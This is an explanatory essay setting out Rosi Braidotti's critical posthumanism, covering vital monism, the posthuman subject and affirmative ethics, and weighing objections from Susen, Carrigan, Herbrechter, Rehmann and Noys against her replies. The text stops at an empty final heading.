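# Criticisms of Rosi Braidotti's critical posthumanism and her replies

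## What Braidotti means by the posthuman

Humanism is the view that human beings share a nature, usually centred on reason and autonomy, which grounds their worth and rights. Critical posthumanism is a current in philosophy and the humanities that attacks this view and the habit of placing the human species at the centre of everything. Rosi Braidotti's version also offers a new account of the self, or "subject", to replace the humanist one. Her work is read in many countries, but critics object to its style, politics and treatment of technology.

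Braidotti is a feminist philosopher and professor emerita at Utrecht University. She grew up in Italy and Australia and studied in Paris with Michel Foucault, Luce Irigaray and Gilles Deleuze. She learned from them to distrust universal claims about "Man". Her theory of matter and her ethics are based on Deleuze's reading of the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza.

In the biography on her website, Rosi Braidotti (2026) describes three of her books as a trilogy on the posthuman. *The Posthuman* (2013) sets out her position, *Posthuman Knowledge* (2019) applies it to the self, research and the academic humanities, and *Posthuman Feminism* (2022) applies it to feminist theory. The trilogy remains the fullest statement of the theory. The clearest short statement is probably *Posthuman, All Too Human*, the Tanner Lectures she gave at Yale in 2017. Braidotti's second *Posthuman Knowledge*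 (2025) shares its title with the 2019 monograph but is a separate, short book that grew out of a Harvard lecture. She also co-edited *Posthuman Convergences* (2025), and her own list of books has three titles for 2026, on Deleuze, feminism and Europe after nationalism.

### The argument in four steps

In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti uses Leonardo da Vinci's Vitruvian Man, the naked figure inside a circle and a square, to represent the whole humanist tradition. Humanists took the drawing as an image of humanity as such, but feminist and anti-colonial critics saw a male, white, European, handsome and able-bodied figure. Braidotti thinks that using one kind of human being as the standard not only excludes most people but also makes anyone who differs from him count as less. She sorts those treated as lesser into "sexualized" others (women above all), "racialized" others (colonised and non-European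 peoples) and "naturalized" others (animals, plants and the earth).

In her Tanner Lectures, Braidotti gives two cases from the age of revolutions. Olympe de Gouges wrote a declaration of the rights of woman in 1791, arguing that the universal ideal did nothing for women, and was later guillotined. Toussaint L'Ouverture tried to extend the principle of equality to the enslaved people of Haiti, and the French suppressed him by force. Braidotti concludes from such cases that "human" has never been a neutral word for a species, because it marks who has access to rights.

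In *The Posthuman*, Braidotti counts emancipation, solidarity and equality among humanism's most valuable legacies. She admits that anti-humanists often end up defending humanist ideals, and her own favourite is freedom. But she thinks these goods cannot be separated from the harms that come with them, because individualism leads to egotism and self-determination can turn into domination.

Her second step is post-anthropocentrism, the rejection of the idea that the human species stands above other forms of life. The critique of Man leaves that idea open, and Braidotti gives post-anthropocentrism a separate history. Braidotti (2019), in *Transversal Posthumanities*, criticizes women's studies, postcolonial studies and neighbouring fields for leaving human-centredness unexamined while they criticized the idea of Man. Biotechnology firms were quicker to treat species as equivalent, in the sense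 that all of them are for sale, because they profit from seeds, cells, animals and human material alike. Braidotti (2016), in *Posthuman Critical Theory*, calls this equivalence "devious". She wants an equality based on something other than price, which is one reason she needs a theory of life.

Braidotti's third step is to claim that the critique of Man and the critique of species hierarchy are now converging, during both the "Fourth Industrial Revolution" of digital and biological technologies and the "Sixth Extinction", the current mass loss of species. One of her examples is the death of the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi in October 2011. French jets and an American Predator drone bombed his convoy before rebels killed him. The drone flew from a base in Sicily, and its operator sat near Las Vegas. Braidotti asks whether such an operator still counts as a pilot. She argues more broadly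 that "humanity" has become an urgent concern just as people have stopped agreeing on what the word covers.

Fourth, Braidotti argues that we need a new account of the subject. The sociologist Bruno Latour and others in science and technology studies would rather drop the notion and describe networks of people and things. Braidotti replies that norms, communities and political institutions all presuppose somebody who holds the norms, belongs to the community and answers for what happens. She proposes the posthuman subject, a self made up of its relations to other people, other living things, the earth and machines. The relations come before the self, but the self that forms in them has a body and a place and is accountable for both. She describes the collective version of this subject with the formula "We are in this together but we are not one and the same."

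A reader could accept the history of exclusion, and even the equality of species, without accepting the theory of matter on which Braidotti bases this subject.

### Matter, life and power

Vital monism is the doctrine, drawn from Spinoza and Deleuze, that there is one kind of matter and that it organises itself. It is a monism because it rejects any division of the world into two basic sorts of thing, such as mind and body or nature and culture. "Vital" means that matter is active and does not need a mind to shape it; Braidotti (2018), in *A Theoretical Framework for the Critical Posthumanities*, calls it "intelligent and self-organizing". On this view, a person, a fungus and a computer network are variations of the same matter that differ in what they can do.

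Braidotti is arguing here against social constructivism, the approach behind Simone de Beauvoir's remark that one is not born but becomes a woman. That remark depends on a clear distinction between what nature gives and what society makes. Braidotti grants that the distinction has served progressive politics well, but holds that science and technology have largely blurred it. Lab-grown meat is an example. In 2013 researchers at Maastricht University grew a burger from stem cells and calf serum for $325,000. In the Tanner Lectures four years later, Braidotti put the price at just over $11. A monist would think it a poor question whether such a burger is natural or artificial, because the cells and the laboratory belong to one continuous process.

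Zoe is Braidotti's word for the life force shared by all living things. She contrasts it with bios, which is life as organised by human society, for example through citizenship and pensions. Dolly, the sheep that Scottish scientists cloned in 1996, is one of her emblems for the commercial use of zoe, in which laboratories recombine living material for farming, cosmetics and drugs. She sometimes writes as if zoe meant only nonhuman life, but her argument for equality among species requires it to include human life too. She also distinguishes her use of the term from that of the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben. He defines zoe negatively, while she sees it as a productive, impersonal force that moves people whether or not they consent.

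Because technology is also part of the one self-organising matter, Braidotti extends the idea beyond living things to what she calls a zoe/geo/techno assemblage. Deleuze and his co-author Félix Guattari used "assemblage" to mean a working combination of unlike parts, which here are living beings, the earth and machines. The greenhouses of El Ejido in Spain, which Braidotti showed her audience at Yale, are a fair example. Crops, land and technology built for efficiency work there as one system. The greenhouses also show that some parts of a closely joined assemblage can still be treated as disposable. Braidotti says they look like moon stations, and adds at once that unregistered migrants pick most of the produce.

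Braidotti analyses such arrangements using two Latin terms, *potestas* for power as domination and *potentia* for power as the capacity to act. *Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism* glosses them as "confining" and "empowering", and credits Foucault with the insight that power is both. She gives universities as an example. For a long time the humanities took Man as their norm and shut out the experience of everyone else, which is potestas. In her account, the people they excluded then exercised potentia by building women's studies, postcolonial studies and similar fields, which developed methods and concepts that the older disciplines lacked.

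Braidotti's affirmative ethics follows from this account of power. She argues that ethics should turn harm and resistance into new capacities to act, and not rest on opposition alone. Following Spinoza, she holds that hatred, resentment and despair are bad because people who feel them can do less and relate to fewer others, and that whatever increases those powers is good. In the Tanner Lectures, she divides refusal into "I prefer not to" and "I desire otherwise", and the second part has to draw on possibilities that present conditions do not supply. In *The Posthuman*, she borrows the example of Médecins Sans Frontières from the sociologist Paul Gilroy. Its doctors can condemn a war, but they also build a means of treating the wounded across national borders.

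In the 2016 chapter, Braidotti lists her criteria for this ethics: no profit motive, an emphasis on the collective, acceptance of relations and of "viral contaminations", experiments with untried possibilities, and a new link between theory and practice centred on creativity. She offers these criteria as a frame for experiment, not as moral rules. She also denies that affirmation means making light of suffering.

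### Two uses of one word

A figuration is an image of a kind of subject, such as the nomad or the posthuman, used to map the present and guide political change. The nomad came first, in *Nomadic Subjects* (1994). Fredericksen Neira (2026) explains in *“Sujetos nómades” de Rosi Braidotti* that Braidotti drew on her own moves between countries and languages, but that her nomad need not travel. The nomad is anyone who resists a fixed identity. Vitruvian Man arguably played a similar role in humanism by giving people a picture of what to be.

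Braidotti uses "posthuman" in two senses. The first is the historical condition in which everybody now lives, with its gene editing, drones, refugee camps and dying species. She insists that this condition is already here and carries its own injustices; the posthuman, as she puts it, "is not post-power". The second is a figuration, the relational subject that people might become if they handled the condition well. In *The Posthuman* she calls this second use a "navigational tool". She can therefore describe a brutal condition and recommend a hopeful figuration without contradiction. Her view of time connects the two senses. In the Tanner Lectures she treats the present as both a record of a kind of human being that is disappearing and the beginnings of another, to which the figuration belongs.

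### Neighbouring positions

Braidotti distinguishes three strands of posthuman thought. Thinkers in the reactive strand respond to the upheavals of globalisation by reasserting humanist values. Her example is the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who defends universal values as a remedy for nationalism and relativism, though Nussbaum would probably not call herself a posthumanist. Braidotti welcomes Nussbaum's concern with subjectivity but thinks that a universalism detached from any location leads to a parochial view of who counts as human.

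The analytic strand is Braidotti's name for science and technology studies, which examines how research and machines work in society, and is unrelated to analytic philosophy. Nikolas Rose describes new forms of citizenship that form around biology, and Peter-Paul Verbeek argues that technologies take an active part in human moral decisions. Braidotti finds much of this work useful, especially Rose's. She objects that it stays politically neutral and leaves out subjectivity or, in Verbeek's case, adds a humanist ethics to a posthuman description of technology. She also holds, against Verbeek, that technology is normatively neutral.

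Braidotti's own strand, critical posthumanism, descends from the French philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s, from feminist attacks on universalism and from the anti-colonial writers Frantz Fanon and Aimé Césaire. She also counts as contributors some thinkers who are much more sympathetic to humanism than she is. Gilroy wants to hold Europe to its Enlightenment ideals, and the ecofeminists Maria Mies and Vandana Shiva call for new universal values based on reverence for life.

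Critical posthumanism differs from transhumanism, though the two share some vocabulary. Transhumanists think technology should be used to overcome the biological limits of human beings. Braidotti associates this view with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford until it closed in 2024. For a transhumanist, a posthuman would be a future being with greatly enhanced powers, whereas Braidotti's posthuman subject is a way of understanding people who exist now, enhanced or not. She calls her own leanings "technophilic", but she wants to replace the humanist picture of the self, while transhumanists would keep its rational individual and enhance that individual's abilities. She also faults them for reducing the human being to a brain. The philosopher Francesca Ferrando, an ally whose work Braidotti cites, also separates critical posthumanism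 from transhumanism.

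## Obscure style and an unclear posthuman subject

Braidotti's critics often begin with her prose. In *Reflections on the (Post-)Human Condition* (2022), the sociologist Simon Susen credits her with a powerful framework for thinking about exclusion, engagement and empathy, but he finds parts of her work obscure, long-winded and convoluted. He expects most empirical scientists to distrust both her style and her lack of solid evidence.

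Susen also accuses Braidotti of attacking straw men, such as teleology, the idea that history moves towards a built-in goal. She insists that the posthuman condition is not an evolutionary destiny, and Susen answers that hardly any scholar today would say it was. He has a point about *The Posthuman*, where Braidotti cites Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who died in 1955, for the teleological view of evolution. But the view survives outside the social sciences. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism* (2026), Stefan Herbrechter, a theorist in Braidotti's field, describes a popular belief that technology will inevitably replace humans with posthumans, and he accuses transhumanists of "rampant technological determinism". Braidotti's warning makes sense as a response to these views, even if sociologists do not need it.

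The other example is "disciplinary purity", which Braidotti warns against policing. Susen says that almost nobody in this century pursues it. Yet he also argues that academic disciplines are thriving, that most researchers stay inside them, and that audits and performance reviews have made them stronger. If so, universities can enforce the boundaries without anyone defending purity as an ideal, and Braidotti could fairly object to the practice. But the same facts count against her when she writes of a "nomadic abandoning of disciplines", which Susen reasonably calls an exaggeration at best.

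*Which Enlightenment Do You Prefer?*, ArtReview's review of *Posthuman Feminism*, makes the broader criticism that the book offers a wide range of approved perspectives but not "much argument". For instance, the reviewer says that Braidotti calls binary oppositions instruments of power without explaining why we should give up binaries as such. The reviewer adds that she leaves three assumptions largely unexamined: that Western thought is Eurocentric and the worse for it, that Enlightenment ideals served to hide barbarism, and that "Man" has always stood for white men.

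Braidotti had given an argument about binaries six years earlier, in *A Missing People*, a 2016 conversation with the curator Maria Hlavajova. There she accepts binary oppositions as tools of analysis and rejects only the ranking that comes with them, in which being "different-from" means being "worth-less-than". She does need to show that the ranking comes with the opposition, which is not true of every pair, since odd and even numbers, for example, are not ranked. Her argument therefore depends on the history of particular pairs, such as man and woman or human and animal.

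Braidotti is more open to criticism on the three assumptions. She complains to Hlavajova that scholars have wasted much time proving that humanism's "man" is not at the centre of the universe, which she thinks should always have been obvious. Writers tend not to argue for premises they find obvious. But many humanists would not recognise themselves in her description of humanism. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2022) points out that they often understand humanism as a defence of the qualities of human life that measurement does not capture.

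### The case for strange words

Carrigan had already criticized Braidotti's vocabulary in a 2020 blog post, *Against the theoretical avant-garde, some thoughts against Rosi Braidotti’s PostHumanities*. He objects that she treats new concepts as good in themselves, whether or not social change calls for them. He borrows Roger Burrows's 1997 complaint about the literature on all things "cyber", where theories seemed to go out of fashion as soon as anyone engaged with them. Carrigan thinks scholars who keep replacing their concepts may miss a moving target more often. He also asks how coining so many words helps if, as Braidotti holds, people produce knowledge together.

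Braidotti had defended her style before Carrigan wrote. In *The Posthuman*, she praises her teachers for risking ridicule with language that "shocks established habits", because she thinks critical theory should upset common opinion. In passages of *Posthuman Knowledge* that Carrigan quotes, she adds that weirdness is "a generative notion" and that coining words expresses a person's capacity to "take in" the world and "take it on". These arguments don't show that any particular new word is better than an old one, since a bad coinage can also upset common opinion.

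She makes a better argument for new terms elsewhere in the 2013 book. If nature and culture are continuous, theorists who sort everything into one or the other will keep misdescribing things. Her "zoe/geo/techno assemblage" is arguably justified on these grounds, since no ordinary word joins life, land and machines. The terms that prompted her praise of her teachers are harder to justify. Deleuze and Guattari call cosmic energy "Chaos", explain that Chaos is not chaotic, and then borrow "chaosmos" from James Joyce to join chaos to cosmos. Readers have to set aside the usual meaning of "chaos" before "chaosmos" can help them.

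Braidotti also accepts a standard of clarity. She asks theorists to picture, in "an understandable language", a subject that includes humans, animals and the earth. She seems able to meet this standard when she wants to, as in her conversation with Hlavajova. After several sentences on transversal subjectivities and the "plane of immanence" they compose, she concedes, "That is a mouthful, being philosophy", and then says more briefly that politics begins by composing a "we" that was missing until then. The short version is clear, and it is hard to see what the long one adds for this purpose. Herbrechter holds that making such theory accessible "always involves a compromise on complexity and conceptuality", but the compromise looks small here.

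Carrigan goes further and says that without the Deleuzian vocabulary he can find only platitudes, such as advice to look for opportunities in suffering. That is too harsh a verdict on the whole theory. Vital monism is a claim about what matter is, and many philosophers would deny it, so it is not a platitude.

Besides these general defences, Braidotti has responded to a reviewer, Cohen, by name. In a 2013 review of *The Posthuman* for *New Scientist*, Cohen argued that the topic was too important to leave to academics, or "social science cognoscenti". Braidotti cites the review in a footnote to her 2016 chapter as an example of the "knee-jerk reaction" that postmodernist writing used to provoke in humanists. She does not answer Cohen's point about who gets to take part in the discussion.

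### Susen's dilemma

Plainer prose would not settle what the posthuman subject is. Susen wonders why Braidotti keeps the word "subject", given her roots in poststructuralism, the French movement that treated the self as a product of language and power. Braidotti had already given her reasons. In her reply to Latour, she argued that somebody has to be accountable for what happens. She also describes posthuman research as "neo-foundationalist", meaning that it looks for a new ground for the self in bodies and matter as well as taking the old self apart.

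Susen then points out that Braidotti describes this self as malleable, unpredictable and above all relational, while denying that there is a fixed human essence. He argues that a list of features every human being has is already an account of human nature. This seems right. Braidotti would have to withdraw her rejection of "any lingering notion of human nature", but that would be a small concession. She objects to a conception of human nature centred on reason that people have used to rank one another, and describing all humans as relational does not rank anyone lower.

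His main objection is harder to deal with. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Braidotti holds that "we" are becoming posthuman subjects.
2. "We" covers either everything living, geological and technical, or human beings only.
3. If it covers everything, "subject" no longer distinguishes one kind of thing from another, and we lose any reason to credit humans with more moral agency than the rest.
4. If it covers only human beings, the claim is false. Class, ethnicity, gender, age and ability divide people, and some have become much more posthuman than others.
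5. So the claim is either empty or false.

The wide reading in the third step is fair to Braidotti. In *The Posthuman*, she says that subjectivity is not exclusive to *anthropos*, the human species. She also follows Guattari in extending "autopoiesis", or self-organisation, to machines. The biologist Francisco Varela had reserved the term for living organisms. Guattari equates self-organisation with subjectivity, so on this account a machine has some subjectivity.

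Susen does not consider a second reading of Braidotti. She also calls the subject an assemblage that *includes* nonhuman agents, and an assemblage can be a subject without each of its parts being one. A person may depend on gut bacteria and a pacemaker, for example, without either of them being a person. On this reading, "subject" still distinguishes assemblages that can hold norms and answer for what they do from those that cannot. This also fits the reason she gave against Latour for keeping the word. But her passages on machines support the other reading, and she does not choose between the two.

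### Moral agency

Susen fears a "species relativism" that would put human rights on the same level as the supposed rights of any other being. He argues that a defensible account of moral agency must examine distinctively human faculties, including language, self-awareness, morality and reason, but says he is not defending human supremacy.

He conflates two groups that philosophers usually separate: moral agents, whom we can hold responsible, and moral patients, to whom we owe consideration. A newborn baby, for example, is a patient but not yet an agent. Someone can think a sheep's life matters as much as a human life without thinking that sheep have duties. Braidotti's equality of species is mostly a view about patients, so it does not imply that everything in nature is a moral agent.

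Susen's objection succeeds insofar as Braidotti's theory of matter gives no account of agents, which she needs. When she discusses the drone strike on Gaddafi's convoy, she asks how the operator near Las Vegas differs from the airmen who bombed Hiroshima from the *Enola Gay*. The operator, the satellite link and the aircraft worked as one system, but only the operator can be guilty of anything, and her question would be pointless otherwise. She seems to agree in practice, because when she describes what equality among species would require, she asks for "a modicum of goodwill on the part of the dominant party", meaning humans. She does not ask this of animals or aircraft, and her theory of matter does not explain why.

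### "We are in this together"

The fourth step of the dilemma concerns people. Susen thinks Braidotti's formula "we are in this together but we are not one and the same" is merely rhetorical unless she ties how posthuman people have become to their social position.

The formula has content when it describes a shared condition such as climate change. People are in it together because they all depend on the same climate, but they are not one and the same because some have caused far more of the damage than others. Braidotti takes up the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's question of whether it is fair to call the crisis a common human concern when richer and poorer nations differ so much in their carbon footprints. She adds that it may be risky to accept a "humanity" held together only by fear. In 2016 Braidotti also denied that the posthuman is a new universal, because some people have always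 counted as more fully human than others, and she and Susen agree that these divisions exist.

They disagree over a stronger claim, which Susen quotes from *Posthuman Knowledge*, that "we" are becoming "posthumanist and post-anthropocentric". This claim is about what people believe and how they live. The owner of a factory farm and an animal rights campaigner share an atmosphere, but only the campaigner is giving up the idea of human superiority. The claim is false as a description of everybody, or at least Braidotti has not supported it. It is hard to think of anything that would count against the looser version in the 2016 chapter, where Braidotti allows that people are not posthuman, that they may have been so all along, and that they may still become so, depending on one's starting point.

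Her most promising reply is that she is not describing an existing group. She tells Hlavajova that the posthuman is a navigational tool and "not a substantive concept", and that "we" are "always a missing people" who have yet to come together. This conversation and the 2016 chapter came out years before Susen's article, so they are not replies to him, but they bear on his dilemma. Her examples include campaigns for indigenous land rights, the struggle of unregistered migrants to stay in the European Union, and a transnational movement in which First Nations peoples, anti-colonial groups and media activists oppose global mining companies. None of these groups had to exist in advance, because people with different histories built them around a shared aim.

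If "we" is an invitation, it cannot be false merely because many people have not accepted it, so the fourth step is no longer convincing. But Braidotti then cannot use the same "we" to report what is already happening to everyone, as she often does. Calling the posthuman a tool also does not put it beyond criticism, because a tool can work badly whatever its maker intended. Braidotti does not show, for example, that the idea helps the anti-mining campaigners find allies they would otherwise have missed.

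The reply also leaves open whom to invite. Hlavajova presses Braidotti on this, pointing out that not every collective is worth joining and that fascism also embraces nature. Braidotti answers that historical fascists loved nature because they had turned it into a hierarchy, and she rejects both left-wing and right-wing populism. These limits are sensible, but they come from her opposition to hierarchy and racism, which a humanist could share, and she does not need the figure of the posthuman to reach them.

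### Definitions and figures

Ferrando has done more than Braidotti to settle the vocabulary. In a 2013 article in the journal *Existenz*, Ferrando begins by complaining that "posthuman" has become an umbrella term for several movements, and separates posthumanism from transhumanism, antihumanism and new materialism, the family of theories that treat matter as active. In *Philosophical Posthumanism* (2019), Ferrando defines the position as a move beyond humanism, anthropocentrism and dualism, which here means the habit of dividing the world into opposed pairs.

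These definitions help readers see that someone who hopes to upload a mind to a computer is not a posthumanist in Ferrando's sense. They do not address Susen's dilemma, because they identify a school of thought, while he asks what counts as a subject. Two people could accept all three moves and still disagree about whether only humans are moral agents. The definitions have not produced agreement on the label either. Herbrechter (2025), in *Critical Posthumanism Now*, still finds "unstable meanings" and no consensus on whether "posthumanism" is an adequate name for the changes under way.

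Herbrechter thinks part of the trouble comes from using the posthuman as a figure. In the 2026 essay, he separates posthumanism, a discourse that comes after humanism, from the posthuman, an imagined being onto which people project their desires and anxieties. For transhumanists that being is a kind of technological angel, while for critical posthumanists it is mainly a reminder that nobody agrees on what a human being is. He adds that for Braidotti it has a "more ontological role", meaning that it refers to something real. On this view, people whom humanists never counted as fully human may already be posthuman. He calls the result a "conceptual mess" and proposes to keep the critique of humanism but give up waiting for a successor to the human. His full critique of this "politics of figuration" is a chapter of *(Un)Learning to Be Human?* (2024).

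Braidotti is not waiting for a successor to humanity either, so some of this criticism does not apply to her. But she is partly responsible for the confusion. She uses "posthuman" for a condition, for a political ideal and, on Herbrechter's account, for people who have suffered exclusion, while transhumanists were also using the word for something else. Herbrechter sees a similar problem with "originary technicity", the idea that technology made us human, which Braidotti endorses in her 2016 chapter. He calls its uncritical use "a bit of an own goal", because a transhumanist can reply that a species that was always technological has no reason to resist becoming more so.

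Herbrechter's account of the self is also more definite than Braidotti's. He agrees that beings form through their relations, but insists that a body and a life can still experience themselves as distinct. He extends this to nonhumans capable of experience, which he thinks probably include most biological beings. This would exclude rocks and rivers and, as far as he can tell, present-day machines. Braidotti could adopt this boundary, which is the kind that the third step of the dilemma requires, but she would then have to exclude Guattari's machines.

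### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Jan Rehmann raised a related objection in *Like a Face Drawn in the Sand*, published in *Historical Materialism* in September 2026. He traces an anti-humanist line from Louis Althusser, who reduced subjects to effects of social structures, through Foucault, Deleuze and the early Judith Butler to Karen Barad, who extends agency to matter. Rehmann argues that people who act and intervene disappear from all of these theories. He thinks that erasing what is specific to humans absolves them of responsibility and paralyses them, at a time when ecological catastrophe and a "hightech-fascist transhumanism" threaten humanity and the biosphere.

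In his abstract, Rehmann gives Barad, not Braidotti, as the example of posthumanism, and his criticism does not automatically apply to Braidotti. She does draw on Deleuze, as does the line of thought he attacks, and she calls consciousness "a derivative mode of relating to one's own environment", which would not reassure a critic worried about human agency. But she refuses to give up the subject and describes posthuman ethics as a "grounded form of accountability" based on a sense of collectivity.

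It remains unclear who is accountable within a collective of people, animals, land and machines. If a mine poisons a river, the river and the pumps are part of the assemblage, but it is the company's directors who could have decided otherwise. Herbrechter states this human responsibility more directly than Braidotti does. He holds that humans became what they are through other beings, and that they now have to make decisions in the interest of as many of the planet's inhabitants as possible. Braidotti could say the same without putting humans back at the centre of value, since being more responsible than other beings does not make humans more valuable.

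## Does affirmative ethics weaken the critique of capitalism?

Braidotti hopes that affirmative ethics, which asks people to turn harm into new capacities to act, will help them resist companies like the one whose mine poisons a river. Several critics think it has too much in common with the economy in which such companies thrive. They press different points, but together their complaints make an argument like this:

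1. Companies today profit from mobility, hybridity and invention, and they will sell living material from any species, including our own.
2. Affirmative ethics also prizes mobility, hybridity and invention.
3. Braidotti declines to rest politics on opposition.
4. So when people do something mobile, hybrid and inventive, she has no test for telling whether they are resisting capitalism or adapting to it.

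The criticism starts from Braidotti's own description of capitalism. In a passage of *The Posthuman* that Susen quotes, she calls the global economy "post-anthropocentric" because the market brings every species under the same rule. She goes further in *The Amoderns*, an interview with Heather Davis published in 2016, where she says that business schools from Cardiff to Copenhagen teach Deleuze because he provides "the correct anatomy of advanced capitalism". This is awkward for her because her ethics also comes from Deleuze. If managers can use his account of capitalism, they may be able to use her ethics as well.

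### Hybridity for sale

Herbrechter thinks theorists have already helped capitalism in this way without meaning to. In the 1980s and 1990s they celebrated the cyborg, a being that is part organism and part machine, because it blurred oppressive categories of gender, race and sexuality. He credits them with real cultural gains. But neoliberalism, the programme of extending markets into more of life, was transforming the economy at the same time. It thrived on the same hybrid identities, which firms could sell as lifestyles, while the gap between rich and poor grew. He concludes that philosophical posthumanists often fail to see how they promote a capitalism built on science and technology by continuing to "give it ideas".

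Herbrechter is writing about posthumanism in general and does not name Braidotti in this passage. He also shows only that the theory and the markets developed at the same time. Firms would probably have found lifestyles to sell without reading any theory, so Braidotti's remark about business schools is arguably better evidence of influence than anything he mentions. He does not recommend returning to humanism either, because he thinks calls for a "new humanism" have helped the same kind of capitalism to dominate.

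Carrigan criticises Braidotti by name. While reading *Posthuman Knowledge*, he came to feel that her whole project had "an oddly neoliberal tinge". He compares her assumption that old concepts cannot grasp new realities with the modernising politics of Tony Blair and the sociologist Anthony Giddens. He also thinks much of the book amounts to self-care, in which readers change their outlook, realise their potential and become more effective.

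Braidotti has a good answer to the charge of self-care, although she gave part of it before Carrigan wrote and the rest without mentioning him. She tells Davis that affirmation is "not about optimism and feeling good". Braidotti (2022), in *The Virtual as Affirmative Praxis*, adds that it is a collective practice, not an individual state of mind. Suppose a hospital sends exhausted nurses from one ward on a resilience course, while nurses on another ward organise to change the rota. Both groups try to turn distress into a capacity to act, but only the second tries to change what caused the distress. Affirmative ethics, as she describes it, clearly favours the second group's approach.

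Even a real resemblance does not prove much. Factory owners and trade unions both value discipline, but that hardly makes the unions complicit. The resemblance matters only if Braidotti cannot distinguish the mobility and invention she values from the profitable kind. Someone who puts opposition first can at least begin to draw that distinction by asking what an action is against.

### Politics without opposition

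The critic Benjamin Noys made the general case against affirmation in *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010). He uses "affirmationism" for the tendency of recent continental philosophers to prize creation and production and to distrust negation. Capitalism is itself enormously productive, so he doubts that more creativity will interrupt it, and he argues that political action needs some form of negation. His main chapters deal with Jacques Derrida, Deleuze, Latour, Antonio Negri and Alain Badiou. His argument applies to Braidotti only as far as she agrees with Deleuze.

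In *The Residual Spirituality*, Braidotti argues that political agency "need not be critical in the negative sense of oppositional", and she wants to separate our idea of the subject from "oppositional consciousness". But "need not" leaves room for opposition, and she acknowledges the difficulty in *On putting the active back into activism* (Braidotti, 2009), where she presents it as a paradox. Affirmative politics means giving people social horizons of hope, while critical theory means resisting the present, and it isn't obvious how anyone can do both at once. She proposes an ethics of transformation, in which people become subjects through what they create with others, including nonhuman others, rather than by defining themselves against them.

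A year later, Braidotti replied directly to three readers of her book *Transpositions*, Lisa Baraitser, Patrick Hanafin and Clare Hemmings, in *Powers of Affirmation* (2010). Her 2022 article is not such a reply, since it does not mention Carrigan or Susen and cites Noys only for a later book. But it bears directly on their objections, because in it she says that she does not deny the importance of the negative and assigns it "an analytic, not a substantive, force".

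She means roughly that people have to study what harms them and work through the pain it causes, but should not derive their goal from the harm. The goal comes from what she calls the virtual, the capacities that people and things have not yet realised. She holds that a defeated possibility is never entirely lost, because it lies dormant until some group takes it up again. Olympe de Gouges's call for the rights of woman might be an example, since women in France did not get the vote until 1944. The third premise is therefore too simple. Braidotti thinks politics has to begin with understanding what is wrong, even though she does not base it on opposition.

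Noys could still say that understanding capitalism does nothing to stop it. In a strike, for example, the refusal to work is what costs the employer money. The strikers may also build a strike fund and lasting friendships, but a strike that won its demands without either would still be worthwhile. Braidotti can agree if she counts preventing harm as a way of protecting people's capacity to act. She seems willing to, because she explains the "yes" of affirmation as meaning "I prefer not to comply". If so, her disagreement with defenders of negation is smaller than she makes it sound.

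They disagree more seriously about anger. Braidotti quotes Deleuze's list of the passions that Spinoza called sad, which includes indignation and shame alongside hatred and cruelty. She compares such feelings to a poison and wants people to detoxify themselves. Yet indignation brings many people into politics, and it usually involves a judgement that somebody has acted unjustly. Braidotti wants to keep the judgement and transform the feeling. That may be good advice for a campaigner close to burning out, but it is less obviously good for a worker whose employer also wants her to stop being angry.

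### Refugees as a "resource"

A passage in *Posthuman Knowledge* that Carrigan quotes (p. 148) shows what worries the critics. Braidotti asks for lifelong education for "the former working class of an economy that no longer exists", and for experimental courses for young people who are used to digital technology and do not care about profit. She suggests that universities could enlist refugees and asylum seekers as teachers, and calls them an underused cultural and intellectual "resource". She then makes a pragmatic case for the humanities, arguing that even cognitive capitalism, an economy in which firms profit mainly from knowledge and ideas, will need "generalists, dreamers" and people who can interpret the world freely.

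Carrigan notices that Braidotti mentions class when she describes the people who need retraining, but not when she describes the young people who will get the experimental courses. He suspects the courses are for the better-off. In *The Posthuman*, she complained that neoliberal societies treat the humanities as something like a finishing school for the leisured, and he thinks her own proposal comes close to being one. He finds the remark about asylum seekers grim. He also takes the passage as a sign that Braidotti recognises, on some level, that her posthumanities (the humanities rebuilt around her theory) have an obvious role within capitalism.

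A defender could point to the word "pragmatically" and argue that Braidotti may simply be telling people with money why they should pay for something she values on other grounds. She describes this kind of bargaining to Davis. She says companies have a great deal to gain from universities that invent new concepts, so academics should ask what they will get in return, though she expects most companies not to listen. She also complains that Utrecht kept the profitable parts of the humanities and cut the rest down to a teaching curriculum, which she would have no reason to do if she were content to serve the market.

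The defender also has an argument for the remark about refugees. In the 2022 article, Braidotti argues that people who have lived with exclusion have a head start in imagining fairer societies, because they have had to face truths that others could avoid. Inviting refugees to teach treats them as people who know something, which is better than treating them only as people in need of help.

This is a fair defence of Braidotti's intentions, but it does not justify the passage. The lines Carrigan quotes do not mention pay, legal status or whether refugees want to teach. A university that wanted cheap temporary staff could use the same words. Praising what people learn from hardship can also make the hardship sound like a qualification.

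Another problem is that the bargain with companies offers them the same research that Braidotti opposes to profit. When Davis worries about private money in research, Braidotti answers that the opposite of profit is fundamental research, by which she means experimenting with ideas without looking for applied results. But she has just said that companies stand to gain from innovative universities.

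### Inside the system

Susen makes this complaint in general terms. He reads Braidotti as saying that the posthumanities can take part in corporate culture, finance and industry while subverting neoliberalism, and he accuses her of wanting two incompatible things. He thinks her experimental style of research suits the "new spirit of capitalism", a phrase the sociologists Luc Boltanski and Ève Chiapello used for an economy that turns its critics' demands for freedom and creativity to its own advantage. Susen doubts that anyone can step outside a system that can absorb even radical criticism.

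Braidotti agrees that nobody can stand outside capitalism. She tells Davis that "we are a part of capitalism" and that admitting this is the beginning of wisdom. She thinks Marxist-Leninists, by contrast, imagine themselves outside the system and wait for it to break, when in fact "it bends". This reply is sensible as far as it goes. Susen published his own criticism in a journal owned by a commercial publisher, which does not make it less critical. Absorption by capitalism is a problem for all its critics, not just Braidotti, and Susen himself says that it affects the most radical critiques.

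But someone who admits to being inside the system still needs to know when cooperation has gone too far. Braidotti's usual answer is that power is always both potestas, or domination, and potentia, the capacity to act. *Critical Cartography of Feminist Post-postmodernism* applies the pair to the "difference engine" of advanced capitalism, which has changed the roles of women and colonised peoples. For example, paid work has given many women an income of their own and also put them under a boss. The two terms describe this situation well, but they don't settle whether a woman should take a particular job or a department should accept a particular grant.

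### Looking for a test

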